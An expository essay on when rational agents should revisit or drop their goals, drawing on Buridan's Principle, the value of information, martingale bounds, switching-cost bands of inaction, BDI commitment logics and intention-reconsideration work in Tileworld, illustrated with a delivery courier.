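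Severe dithering therefore requires more than a willingness to reconsider goals. The agent might also ignore how much work remains, or the values of its goals might swing so widely that they outweigh its progress. If the swings are only noise in the reports, the agent could avoid many pointless changes by switching only when another goal looks better by a set margin. If the swings are real, every switch can be sensible and the agent can still finish nothing by the end of the day. An agent that expects such swings has reason to choose shorter goals.

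### Near-ties: why no deadline is completely safe

In an old philosophical puzzle named after Jean Buridan, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, gives the puzzle a mathematical form. He argues that an agent can't be certain of making a discrete choice within any fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously. A discrete choice is one between separate options, such as left or right. The argument runs as follows:

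1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and start the donkey at some position *x* between them. Let *A*ₜ(*x*) be its position after *t* seconds.
2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there. So *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1 at every time *t*.
3. Assume that the donkey, like other physical systems, behaves continuously. At any given time *t*, a small enough change in where it started makes only a small change in where it is.
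4. A continuous function that is 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. So for any *t*, there is a starting position from which the donkey is still between the bales after *t* seconds.
5. By continuity, the same is true of every starting position close enough to that one. The donkey therefore fails to choose in time from a whole range of positions, not just from a single point.
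6. This holds for any *t*, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

For every deadline, the argument shows that there are some positions from which the donkey would fail to choose in time. It doesn't identify a position from which the donkey would never choose. The argument also doesn't depend on how the donkey thinks, so a cleverer donkey has the same problem.

Lamport's modern example is a driver at a railway crossing with a train approaching. If she arrives early enough, she crosses, and if the train gets there first, she waits. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave her on the track when the train comes. She might start to cross, hesitate, and move her foot several times between the brake and the accelerator. The near-tie between crossing and waiting produces something like dithering, although either choice would have been safe if made promptly.

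A rule that she should stop whenever she can't decide doesn't solve the problem, Lamport argues, because she then has to decide whether she is undecided, and that question can have borderline cases too. Tossing a coin has the same weakness, because she first has to recognise that it's time to toss it. Random disturbances don't guarantee a decision either. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands there by chance, Lamport says, they are as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

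These remedies can still make a long delay extremely unlikely. In a simple model, a small preference for one option grows in proportion to its size until it is strong enough to settle the choice. If it starts at a fraction δ of the strength it needs and grows by a factor of e every second, the choice takes ln(1/δ) seconds. If all values of δ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that the agent is still undecided after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*). That is about 1 in 150 after five seconds and 1 in 22,000 after ten.

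Computer engineers rely on the same kind of exponential decline. A computer has to check repeatedly whether an outside device, such as a disk, has signalled for attention. If it checks while the signal is changing, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which some circuits will read as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport says engineers took years to recognise the problem because they didn't believe their circuits could produce such values. Their usual solution is to allow a little more time, for instance by having the computer decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the present one. With well-designed circuits, this makes other kinds of breakdown far more likely than indecision.

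It also helps if the agent can wait safely. Lamport describes a driver who must pass left or right of a tree in the middle of the road. From some starting positions, she will hit the tree unless she can stop. Being able to stop means she can always avoid it, though in rare cases she may sit in front of it for a long time. Similarly, a courier that can pull over before a fork loses time instead of taking a wrong road.

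There is little evidence about how long people can stay stuck between nearly equal options. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper that measured how long people take to make such choices. In theory, this time went to infinity at an exact tie, and the data fitted the formula. But the psychologist drew a finite curve through the data and never mentioned the infinity. Lamport says it is an open question whether this kind of indecision has caused real accidents at crossings, and he accepts that no experiment can show that a decision time has no upper limit. In practice, a decision will occasionally take much longer than anyone expected.

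Frequent revision gives an agent more chances to meet a near-tie. In the model above, an agent that makes one such choice a day would need more than ten seconds to decide about once in sixty years. If it makes a choice every minute of an eight-hour day, this would happen about once every 46 days. A sticky goal doesn't remove near-ties, because the agent still has to decide whether the news is bad enough to reopen the question. If the courier reconsiders at a forecast delay of fifty minutes, reports very close to fifty will be hard to judge. But the courier usually has fewer choices to make, and can keep driving while making them.

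### How strong a case this makes

Fast thinking that uses few resources largely removes the danger of obsolescence and makes a regress less of a burden, since an unnecessary round of thought wastes little. It doesn't prevent dithering, and may make it worse by letting the agent compare its goals more often. The calculation that gave 2,046 steps already assumed that thinking used no time or resources.

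The evidence from artificial agents doesn't support a general prediction that unlimited revision stops an agent from achieving anything. In Pollack's simulated world, the agent that always interrupted its work to weigh changes did worse than the most committed agent, but she describes the difference as "not enormous".

A loose limit on revision can also bring most of the benefit. For the same ten-step goals with an even chance of switching, the ranking of two goals is like a fresh coin toss at every step, so looking less often doesn't change the agent's chance of finding it reversed at each look. If the agent looks after every second step instead of every step, the expected time falls from 2,046 steps to 124, and if it looks after every fifth step, the time falls to 30. But it may then take up to five steps towards a goal that is no longer the better one.

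Unlimited revision can leave an agent with nothing if its tasks are long, switching destroys its progress, and its ranking of goals keeps changing even when it has almost finished. A slow thinker can also end up with nothing if every change makes it start over. An agent in these conditions needs some limit on when it reconsiders its goals, but the limit may not have to be strict. Many agents that revise often will only be slower than they could have been, and some will lose almost nothing.

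## What a constant stream of information should change

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, provided the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to evidence) and then chooses the best option. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the idea back to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The theorem makes it look like a mistake for an agent to reconsider its goals only now and then, because the agent seems to be wasting information.

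### The case for listening to everything

Suppose the courier is still at the warehouse, choosing between the depot trip, which pays 90, and three hours of local orders, which pay 60. There is a 20% chance that the road is closed and the trip pays nothing. The trip is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average, so the courier sets out. If it could first find out for free whether the road was closed, it would take the trip when the road was open and the local orders when it wasn't. It would then expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84, so a report on the road is worth 84 − 72 = 12.

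The general proof works the same way. For each report *k* and each action *j*, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the utility of the action in the cases where that report arrives, weighted by how likely those cases are. An agent that decides now has to pick one action for all the reports, and an agent that decides later can pick a different one for each:

- Deciding now is worth max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *g*(*k*, *j*).
- Deciding after the report is worth Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *g*(*k*, *j*).

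The second amount can't be smaller, because an agent that waits for the report can still do what it would have done without it. It is larger only if some possible report would change the agent's choice. If the worst possible news were a delay that cut the depot fee to 70, the courier would go whatever it heard, so the news would be worth nothing to it.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes something more or less likely without settling it. Suppose a blurred traffic camera will leave the courier believing the chance that the road is closed is either 10% or 60%. For these to average out at the original 20%, the reassuring picture must have a probability of 80%. The trip is worth 81 after that picture, and after the worrying one the courier takes the local orders for 60. The average is 76.8, so even the blurred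 picture is worth 4.8.

The argument so far compares deciding now with looking once and then deciding, but an information feed always has another message coming. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and put off its decision. If it does so every time, it never acts. Good's theorem seems to justify each delay, but the policy of always delaying is worthless, so Skyrms concludes that one has to evaluate a way of deliberating as a whole. A courier that reads while it drives avoids this problem, since reading a message doesn't hold up the delivery.

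### What a real feed does to the proof

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. A real stream of information can violate several of these assumptions.

Reading a message takes time, so few messages are free. If the courier earns 30 an hour and stops for a minute to study a message, the message costs it 0.50. The report on the road was worth 12, enough to justify stopping for 24 minutes. But a message with a 1% chance of changing the courier's choice, and an average gain of 20 when it does, is worth only 0.20. The courier should leave it unread, even though such messages are occasionally very useful. The cost is higher for an agent that restarts its deliberation after every interruption.

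The proof also assumes that the agent has the same options after the report as before it. If the courier waits until noon to hear about the road, the depot may have given away the courier's unloading slot. If the courier sets off at once and the news arrives on the way, turning round takes time and fuel. The news still can't make this courier worse off on average, as long as it takes that time and fuel into account, because it can always drive on. But it can no longer pursue whichever goal looks better at the moment.

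Another assumption is that the agent will later use the information as it would now want to. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, consider an agent whose preferences change over time. It has to decide whether to consume something that may harm it later, and it can learn for free how harmful it is. They show that the agent may choose to stop learning if it can't commit itself in advance.

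A former smoker can have reason not to find out how harmful a cigarette is. Suppose she always gives anything in the future half the weight of the present. A cigarette brings her 10 units of pleasure at once and either 15 or 30 units of harm later, and she thinks the two amounts of harm are equally likely. The average harm is 22.5, which she counts as 11.25, so she doesn't smoke. If she learned that the harm was only 15, she would count it as 7.5 and smoke, for a gain of 2.5. But she would then smoke on later days too. Today she gives half weight to both the pleasure and the harm of a later cigarette, so she counts each one as a loss of 2.5. One later cigarette would cancel today's gain, and a second would leave her worse off than if she hadn't found out.

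Carrillo and Mariotti find that in their model every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is better for the agent's successive selves than one in which it learns everything. This result depends on the agent being unable to commit itself. If the former smoker could count on keeping her goal after reading the news, she could read it safely, so a sticky goal can partly replace ignorance.

Sometimes an agent can't trust what a source will do to its beliefs. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expects the sirens to persuade him that the rocks are harmless. If he is told today that he will end up thinking so, he still has every reason to fear the rocks. He does well to stop his crew from hearing the song and to have himself tied up. (A source that is merely biased is less of a problem. If the courier knows that a dispatcher praises every local order, it can mark the praise down.)

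Finally, checking something can change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it earlier to make sure. Other people's reactions can have the same effect. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon who predicts choices well has put money in whichever of two boxes she expects the chooser not to take. Leaning towards one box gives him evidence that the money is in the other, so he may go back and forth without ever choosing. The extra information comes from his own deliberation, and if deliberating further might leave him with no box at all, he may do better to choose at once. A courier could have a similar problem if customers learned that it reads every offer and started posting attractive ones just to lure it closer.

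### Learning the answer to a fixed question

Even when news is free and honest, how often it should change an agent's goal depends on whether the agent is learning a fixed fact, such as which of two roads is shorter, or tracking something that changes, such as the price of a delivery.

For a fixed question, let *p* be the probability that goal A is better than goal B, given everything the agent has learned so far. The agent's expected value of *p* tomorrow must equal *p* today. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to raise *p* on average, it would already have reason to raise it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." The agent may still expect *p* to move. At 0.5, for instance, it might expect a 90% chance of a rise to 0.55 and a 10% chance of a fall to 0.05.

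But *p* can't keep making large swings for ever. Suppose the agent starts out on A, moves to B when *p* falls to *a*, and returns to A when *p* rises to *b*. The mathematician Joseph Doob's upcrossing inequality, which Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, apply to changes of mind, limits how many returns it can expect. A betting argument shows why:

1. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if A is better. Its fair price is always *p*.
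2. The agent buys a ticket whenever it moves to B and sells it whenever it returns to A. Each return earns it at least *b* − *a*.
3. It may be left with one unsold ticket, on which it can't lose more than *a*.
4. Nobody can expect to make a profit by trading at fair prices. If *N* is the expected number of returns, (*b* − *a*)*N* − *a* can't be more than zero, so *N* is at most *a*/(*b* − *a*).

The size of the gap between *a* and *b* matters a lot. The last column uses a related result, Dubins' inequality, which says that the probability of *n* or more returns is at most (*a*/*b*)*ⁿ*.

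| Moves to B at | Returns to A at | Expected returns, at most | Chance of ten or more returns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 24.5 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.02% |

These limits are loose. An agent that starts at *p* = 0.5 can expect at most half as many returns as the third column allows, because *p* also can't rise above 1.

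With no gap, there is no such limit. Leike and Hutter construct data streams in which, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the balance of support keeps shifting between two hypotheses. A method that always adopts the hypothesis with the shorter description would keep switching forever, with a new round of computation each time. The shifts get smaller, and the two hypotheses end up almost equally well supported, so the method gains almost nothing by switching.

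The limits apply to what the agent itself expects, and they describe what will happen only if its probabilities are sound, so they are useful as a check. If a courier with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 has returned to the same goal ten times, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Probably the courier is overreacting to its messages, or the question isn't fixed.

A new goal that is probably slightly better can still be the wrong choice if it might turn out to be much worse, so an agent also has to consider how much it could gain or lose by switching. Comparing probabilities is enough only when switching wrongly and staying wrongly would do about the same harm.

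### When the answer itself keeps changing

Prices, traffic and orders keep changing, so the evidence about them never settles on a final answer. The local orders may really be better at ten o'clock, the depot trip at eleven, and the local orders again at noon. An agent that changed its mind each time would be right each time, and the number of changes would keep growing. The upcrossing limit doesn't apply here, so something else has to keep the agent from switching too often.

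If an agent loses something by switching goals, it should keep its current goal when another looks only slightly better. Economists use the term "band of inaction" for the range of advantages too small to justify a switch. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) calculates how wide this band should be for a trader who can bet on a price rising or falling and pays a fee to change sides. The same mathematics applies to an agent with two goals.

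Let *x* be the amount per hour by which goal B is currently better than goal A, so *x* is negative when A is better. Suppose *x* moves as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Its changes don't depend on earlier ones, average zero, and have a standard deviation of *s*√*t* over *t* hours. The agent loses *k* each time it switches. It values later gains as much as present ones, and its work has no end date. It moves to B when *x* rises to *h* and back to A when *x* falls to −*h*.

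To find the best *h*, take an agent that is still on A when *x* is a tiny amount *u* short of *h*. It can switch now or wait.

1. If *x* goes on to reach *h*, the agent would have switched there anyway, so switching early costs nothing extra. If *x* falls to −*h* first, the agent has to switch back, and has paid 2*k* when it could have stayed where it was.
2. The chance that *x* reaches −*h* first is *u*/(2*h*). The expected extra cost of switching early is therefore 2*k* × *u*/(2*h*) = *ku*/*h*.
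3. Meanwhile, the agent gains *x* an hour by being on B. Let *L*(*x*) be the total it expects to gain before *x* reaches either edge. For Brownian motion, (*s*²/2)*L*″ = −*x*, and *L* is zero at both edges, so *L*(*x*) = *x*(*h*² − *x*²)/(3*s*²). Just below *h*, this is about 2*h*²*u*/(3*s*²).
4. At the best threshold, the gain from switching early equals its cost. Setting 2*h*²*u*/(3*s*²) equal to *ku*/*h* gives

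*h* = (3*s*²*k*/2)^(1/3)

This is the formula that de Lataillade and colleagues reach for a signal that follows Brownian motion. With *s* = 1, it gives the following results for an agent that starts on A with the two goals level:

| Cost of a switch, *k* | Lead needed, *h* | Expected switches in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

### Why small costs make goals so sticky

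Cutting the switching cost by a factor of eight, from 0.08 to 0.01, only halves the band, because small leads are worth very little. A lead of size *h* typically lasts about *h*²/*s*² before it changes substantially, so it is worth roughly *h* × *h*²/*s*² = *h*³/*s*². A lead half as large is worth only an eighth as much. So even a very small switching cost makes the agent ignore a considerable range of leads.

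De Lataillade and colleagues describe a naive rule under which the trader switches as soon as the total future gain from the signal exceeds the fee. The rule is wrong because it counts the gain as if the trader would keep the new position forever, when the trader may soon have to switch again. It also ignores the option to wait and switch later. For an agent whose *x* follows Brownian motion, the naive rule would justify switching for even a tiny lead, because a lead that lasted forever would eventually make up for the loss from switching.

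A band of zero width leads to endless switching. Once Brownian motion touches zero, it crosses zero infinitely many times in any period immediately afterward, however short. A real agent looks only at intervals, but the more often it looks, the closer it gets to this limit. With *s* = 1 and the goals level at the start, an agent that always follows the leader can expect about 5 switches in the first hour if it looks once a minute, about 38 if it looks once a second, and about 1,200 if it looks every millisecond. If each switch loses the agent 0.01, the one that looks every millisecond can expect to lose about 12 in that hour. With the band of 0.25, it would expect to lose less than 0.02, however often it looked.

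Economists had found the same pattern in the behaviour of firms. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, asked when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product follows a random walk. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make, the interest on the cost of entering comes to 1 a unit, and leaving is free. Dixit found that the firm should wait for the price to rise beyond 11 before it enters and to fall beyond 10 before it leaves, rather than act as soon as the price crosses either level. His numerical solutions gave a significant gap even for small sunk costs. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991), he derived explicit formulas that help to explain why even a slight difficulty in reversing a decision matters so much.

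Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a temporary change can have a permanent effect. If the price rises far enough for a firm to enter and then falls back to where it was, the firm stays. Likewise, two couriers with the same beliefs and final values can be right to pursue different goals if the lead is inside the band and they reached it from opposite sides. You couldn't tell which goal either courier should have from the current facts alone.

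The general pattern is better supported than the exact formula. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, another study of firms, confirms that the band tends to widen as sunk costs rise for a broad class of random processes. But it finds that the effect of volatility depends on the process. With Brownian motion, a lead that is eight times as volatile needs a band four times as wide. The agent still switches more often, because the lead crosses the wider band in about a quarter of the time.

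De Lataillade and colleagues also work out the threshold for leads that fade. If a lead shrinks at a rate of ε an hour and otherwise hardly moves, the threshold is about *k*ε, because a lead of that size gains just enough before it fades to cover the cost of the switch. For instance, if a rush-hour surcharge fades at a rate of 2 an hour, a switch that costs 1 is worth making only when the lead is at least about 2 an hour. If the lead instead jumps so much at every step that its present value barely helps predict the next one, the agent should switch only when the gain from a single step covers the cost.

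The formula needs a further adjustment for goals that are rewarded only on completion, because it assumes a constant loss from switching and an endless future. As the courier drives, it has more progress to lose by switching and less time in which another goal could make up for the loss. The formula is then only a rough guide to how large a lead to ignore.

### Receiving, updating and reopening

Suppose the courier's goal is to clear the orders north of a river, but it could go south instead. Crossing costs it 1, or two minutes' earnings. One side's lead over the other in hourly earnings changes over an hour with a standard deviation of 6. The formula gives a threshold for switching of (3 × 36 × 1/2)^(1/3), or about 3.8 an hour. For this courier, receiving news, updating its beliefs and reopening its goal are separate steps, and each needs its own test.

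The courier should receive a message if the expected gain is worth more than the attention it takes. It can save attention by reading messages in batches. The lead typically changes by about 1.7 over five minutes, less than half the threshold, so a courier that checks every five minutes will rarely miss much. Over half an hour the typical change is 4.2, and by then the courier could easily be on the wrong side of the river without knowing it. Software designers can filter incoming events for the same purpose, and people do something similar when they attend mainly to news that bears on their current goal.

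When the courier reads a message, it should update its beliefs fully, even if it keeps its goal. If it biased its estimates in favour of the north, it would misjudge its arrival times and make promises it couldn't keep. It would also notice too late when several small pieces of news had together raised the south's lead above the threshold.

Reopening the goal takes a larger lead than updating the estimate does. If the south is ahead by 2 an hour, the courier updates its estimate and keeps delivering in the north. If the lead reaches 5, the courier has reason to stop and compare the two sides properly, including details that its estimate leaves out. It may find that another courier has already taken the best southern orders, and stay in the north.

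## Rules for dropping or reopening a goal

An agent that keeps its goals by default still needs rules for giving them up. Some rules require the agent to drop a goal, while others only require it to reconsider whether to keep the goal. For example, a courier might drop a delivery if the order is cancelled, but only reconsider it if a better offer comes in.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop the goal. An agent with what they call a persistent goal keeps it until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. In symbols, an agent *x* has the persistent goal *p* if

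GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

BEL stands for "believes", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and □ for "from now on". BEFORE[*A*, *B*] means that *B* can't become true unless *A* has been true first. In words:

1. The agent is aiming for futures in which *p* becomes true later.
2. It believes that *p* isn't true yet.
3. It won't stop aiming for *p* until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

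Strictly, the third condition only forbids the agent from giving up too early. The agent has to stop because of another of Cohen and Levesque's assumptions, that an agent aims only for futures it believes possible. Once the courier believes its crate can never reach the depot, it no longer believes any future with the delivery is possible, so it can't keep aiming for one.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent with this kind of commitment as "fanatically committed". (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker, relativised version, which adds an escape condition *q*. The agent may then also drop the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false:

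BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* describes an agent that pursues a goal until it is achieved, known to be impossible or no longer relevant. The goal is relevant as long as a condition *q* holds, which for the courier might be "the customer wants the crate at the depot".

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes it can achieve it, and an open-minded agent also drops one when it no longer wants the outcome.

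The table applies all five rules to a courier that is on its way to the depot and wants to deliver the crate only because the customer will pay for it:

| What the courier learns | Persistent goal | Persistent while the customer wants the crate | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crate has already arrived on another truck | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| The depot has closed for good | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
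| The customer no longer wants the crate | Keep | May drop | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| A slightly better order has appeared | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A much better order has appeared | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can't intend what it believes is impossible, so the blind courier can keep its goal after the depot closes only by refusing to believe that it has closed. The single-minded courier accepts that the depot has closed, but if the customer cancels instead, it will still take the crate there.

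A persistent goal and a single-minded intention look the same in the table, but they lead to different actions when the courier is unsure whether it can deliver. Suppose it hears conflicting reports about whether the depot has closed for good. A courier with a persistent goal drives on because it doesn't believe that delivery is impossible, whereas a single-minded one gives up because it no longer believes that delivery is possible. If its information feed is full of rumours, the single-minded courier may abandon many trips it could have finished.

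None of the five rules separates a slightly better order from a much better one. A designer could change this by choosing a different escape condition, *q*. If *q* is "no other order pays more than this one", the courier may leave for either order. If *q* is "no other order pays at least 40 more", it may leave only for the much better one. The relativised definition can therefore express almost any policy, but the designer must still decide which one to use. An open-minded courier would likewise give up the depot if a better order made it stop wanting the delivery, but the rule doesn't specify how much better the order must be.

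Programmers can build part of such a rule into the way an agent stores its goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents a programming language called GOAL, in which an agent stores its beliefs and goals separately and can't have a goal that follows from its beliefs. As soon as the courier records that the crate is at the depot, it loses the goal of getting the crate there. The depot's closure doesn't remove the goal automatically, because "the crate is at the depot" still describes a consistent state of affairs, so the programmer has to include an explicit instruction to drop it.

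### Deadlines, assumptions and rival goals

An agent can follow a rule about dropping goals and still be useless. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a household robot called Bobby, based on a similar robot in Cohen and Levesque's paper. The first version of Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean the house, and leaves the cleaning when someone else wants snow removed from a car. After complaints, the manufacturer makes Bobby keep its commitments. The new version puts off buying the ingredients for dinner until the last moment, is held up by an open bridge, and reaches the shop minutes after it has closed. A third version keeps to a timetable but can't rearrange it, so when a three-hour cleaning job at noon overlaps with its two o'clock shopping trip, it also fails to provide dinner.

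The second Bobby never gave up its goal while the goal was still reachable, so it met the definition of a persistent goal, which requires only that the agent aim for the outcome at some later time. Van Zee and colleagues therefore attach a time to each intended action and treat whatever the action requires as an assumption. Bobby can intend to cook tonight without knowing that the guests will come, but it must drop that intention once it believes they won't.

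Under this rule, dropping one intention can require an agent to drop others. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cook it. If it learns that it can't afford the food, it drops the intention to buy it. It then no longer has grounds to believe that it will be able to cook, so it drops that intention too. But an agent can also keep its intentions coherent in unwelcome ways. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, Bobby can't afford both food and cleaning equipment, but could rob a bank between the two purchases. If that is the only way to carry out both intentions, keeping them may commit Bobby to the robbery, even if it would much rather avoid it.

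Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give an agent much more freedom to change its goals. Their agent ranks everything it would like to achieve and chooses its goals again at every step. It starts at the top of the list and adopts each item that is possible and compatible with those already chosen. It keeps the others on the list in case they become possible later.

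In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with both wealth and happiness, so it pursues those two. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD is now the highest-ranked goal it can achieve, so the agent adopts it and gives up happiness, even though happiness is as achievable as before and the agent still wants it. An agent with happiness as a persistent goal couldn't have given it up in this situation.

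Khan and Lespérance call their agent idealised and acknowledge a trade-off between having the best set of goals and being committed to the goals one has. They concede that the agent arguably wastes resources by choosing its goals again at every step. They would like a later version to reopen its goals only under specific conditions, which raises the question of what those conditions should be.

### Filtering options and letting some back in

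The architecture that Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed in 1988 is the starting point for most answers. According to Cariani, later researchers named it IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its intentions (organised into plans) and a library of plans it knows how to carry out. When a new option comes up, the agent handles it in three steps:

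1. A filter checks whether the option is compatible with the agent's current plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
2. If the option is incompatible, the agent ignores it unless it triggers a second mechanism, the filter override.
3. The agent deliberates about the options that have come through either way, and may add one of them to its plans.

The override settles only when the agent reconsiders a goal. Deliberation then settles whether the agent revises it.

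Cariani stresses that the override has to take much less computation than deliberation. Suppose deliberating about an option takes *C* minutes, the override test takes *c* minutes, and a fraction *f* of the incompatible options pass the test and go on to deliberation. The agent then spends an average of *c* + *fC* minutes on each incompatible option, so the test saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *f*)*C*. A courier that gets twelve incompatible offers an hour and needs five minutes to deliberate about each would spend the whole hour deliberating. With a six-second test that one offer in ten passes, it would spend about seven minutes. If the test took four and a half minutes and the same share of offers passed, it would save no time.

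A test this quick will make mistakes. Cariani points out that if it could always tell which options the agent would choose after deliberating, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. The courier will sometimes waste time considering an order that it then rejects. It will also sometimes ignore an order that it would have chosen, and it may never find out. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, unless the test uses better information.

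A timer is the policy that needs the least computation. In experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every step, a "bold" agent reconsiders only after completing its current plan, and agents in between reconsider after a fixed number of steps. Cariani would call an agent that never changes its plans "stubborn" rather than "bold". He also expects a good override to do better than any timer, because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed, not only on how much time has passed.

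Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proposed a standard for judging all such policies. According to the summary in *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999), an optimal agent deliberates whenever doing so will change its intentions, and never otherwise. No real agent can follow this rule, because it would have to know the result of its deliberation beforehand. The standard also does not take into account whether the change is worth the time spent deliberating. A courier that stopped for five minutes to deliberate and switched to an order worth one unit more would meet the standard, even though five minutes of driving is worth 2.50 units.

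### A threshold on value

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built an early override for Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their agent reconsiders when another hole is worth more than its current one by a set margin *v*:

score of the other hole − score of the current hole > *v*

The rule resembles the band of inaction, but its margin controls when the agent thinks, not when it switches. With a large *v*, the agent rarely looks at other holes. If *v* is minus infinity, every hole passes the test and the agent is fully cautious.

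The test takes almost no computation because the agent can see every hole's score. The agent can then use a fuller measure when it deliberates. One that Pollack and Ringuette suggest, which Cariani reproduces, divides the score of a hole by the distance involved in filling it:

score / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

This makes both kinds of mistake easy to see. Let *v* be 2, and suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 that is four steps away and needs one tile, three steps from the hole. By the fuller measure, this hole rates 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6. If a hole worth 9 opens ten steps away, with its tile ten steps further on, the agent reconsiders, but finds that the new hole rates only 9/30 = 0.3. If a hole worth 5 opens next to the agent, with a tile next to the hole, the agent ignores it, although it rates 5/3, or about 1.7, by far the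 highest of the three.

Cariani accepts the rule as a tool for running simulations, but objects that it is too closely tied to Tileworld's points. Even a small change in the task can make the rule unsuitable. Suppose the agent needs to reach 50 points as early as possible and has 48. It is on its way to a distant hole worth 8 when a hole worth 2 opens beside it. Filling the small hole would complete the task at once, but the agent would not consider it under any positive margin.

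A natural repair is to replace the score with overall desirability, meaning everything that makes one option more attractive to the agent than another. The small hole would then pass the test. Cariani raises two objections. The less serious one is that desirability has no natural unit, so a margin of 5, like a difference of five degrees, means nothing until someone specifies a scale. A designer can deal with that by setting the margin for a particular scale. His main objection is that the agent usually can't see an option's overall desirability. It has to work it out from scores, distances and its wider aims, which is much the same work as deliberating. The new override would be more accurate, but it would take nearly as long as the deliberation it is supposed to prevent.

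### Estimating what further thought is worth

Another approach is to treat thinking as one of the things an agent can do, and to compare it with acting. This is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, base their version on a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. At any moment the agent has a default action, such as the next step of its current plan. If it deliberates first, it may find a better action. The value of a piece of deliberation *d* is

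*V*(*d*) = E[*U*(*a*_d)] − E[*U*(*a*₀)] − *T*(*d*)

Here *a*_d is the action the agent would choose after deliberating, *a*₀ is the default action, E[*U*] is the expected utility of each, and *T*(*d*) is the utility lost to the time deliberation takes. The agent carries out the deliberation with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts.

The courier can weigh stopping to think the same way it weighs stopping to read a message. If it loses 2.50 by stopping and would gain 20 on average from a better goal, it should stop whenever its chance of finding one is more than one in eight. An agent that follows this rule may keep its goal after most of its deliberations. By Wooldridge and Parsons's standard, each deliberation that left the goal unchanged was a mistake, but an agent that avoided them would earn less because it would also miss the few that led to a better goal.

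The agent has to estimate these values before it has done the thinking. Russell and Wefald let it use statistics from similar past situations. They also simplify the calculation by having the agent consider one step of thought at a time, and value it as though the agent would act immediately afterwards. This simplification can stop an agent from starting a useful line of thought. Suppose the courier should switch to another order only if the road is clear and the customer is reliable, and it doubts both. Checking only the road wouldn't change its decision, and neither would checking only the customer, so each check appears worthless. The courier does neither, even if doing both would be well worth the time.

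Schut and Wooldridge reduce the problem further by considering only one kind of thinking, which is deliberating about the agent's intentions. On every cycle, their agent updates its beliefs and then runs a function that decides whether to deliberate or to carry out the next step of its plan. In their simplified Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole to fill it, it carries on as long as

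distance to the intended hole < average distance to all squares / number of new holes

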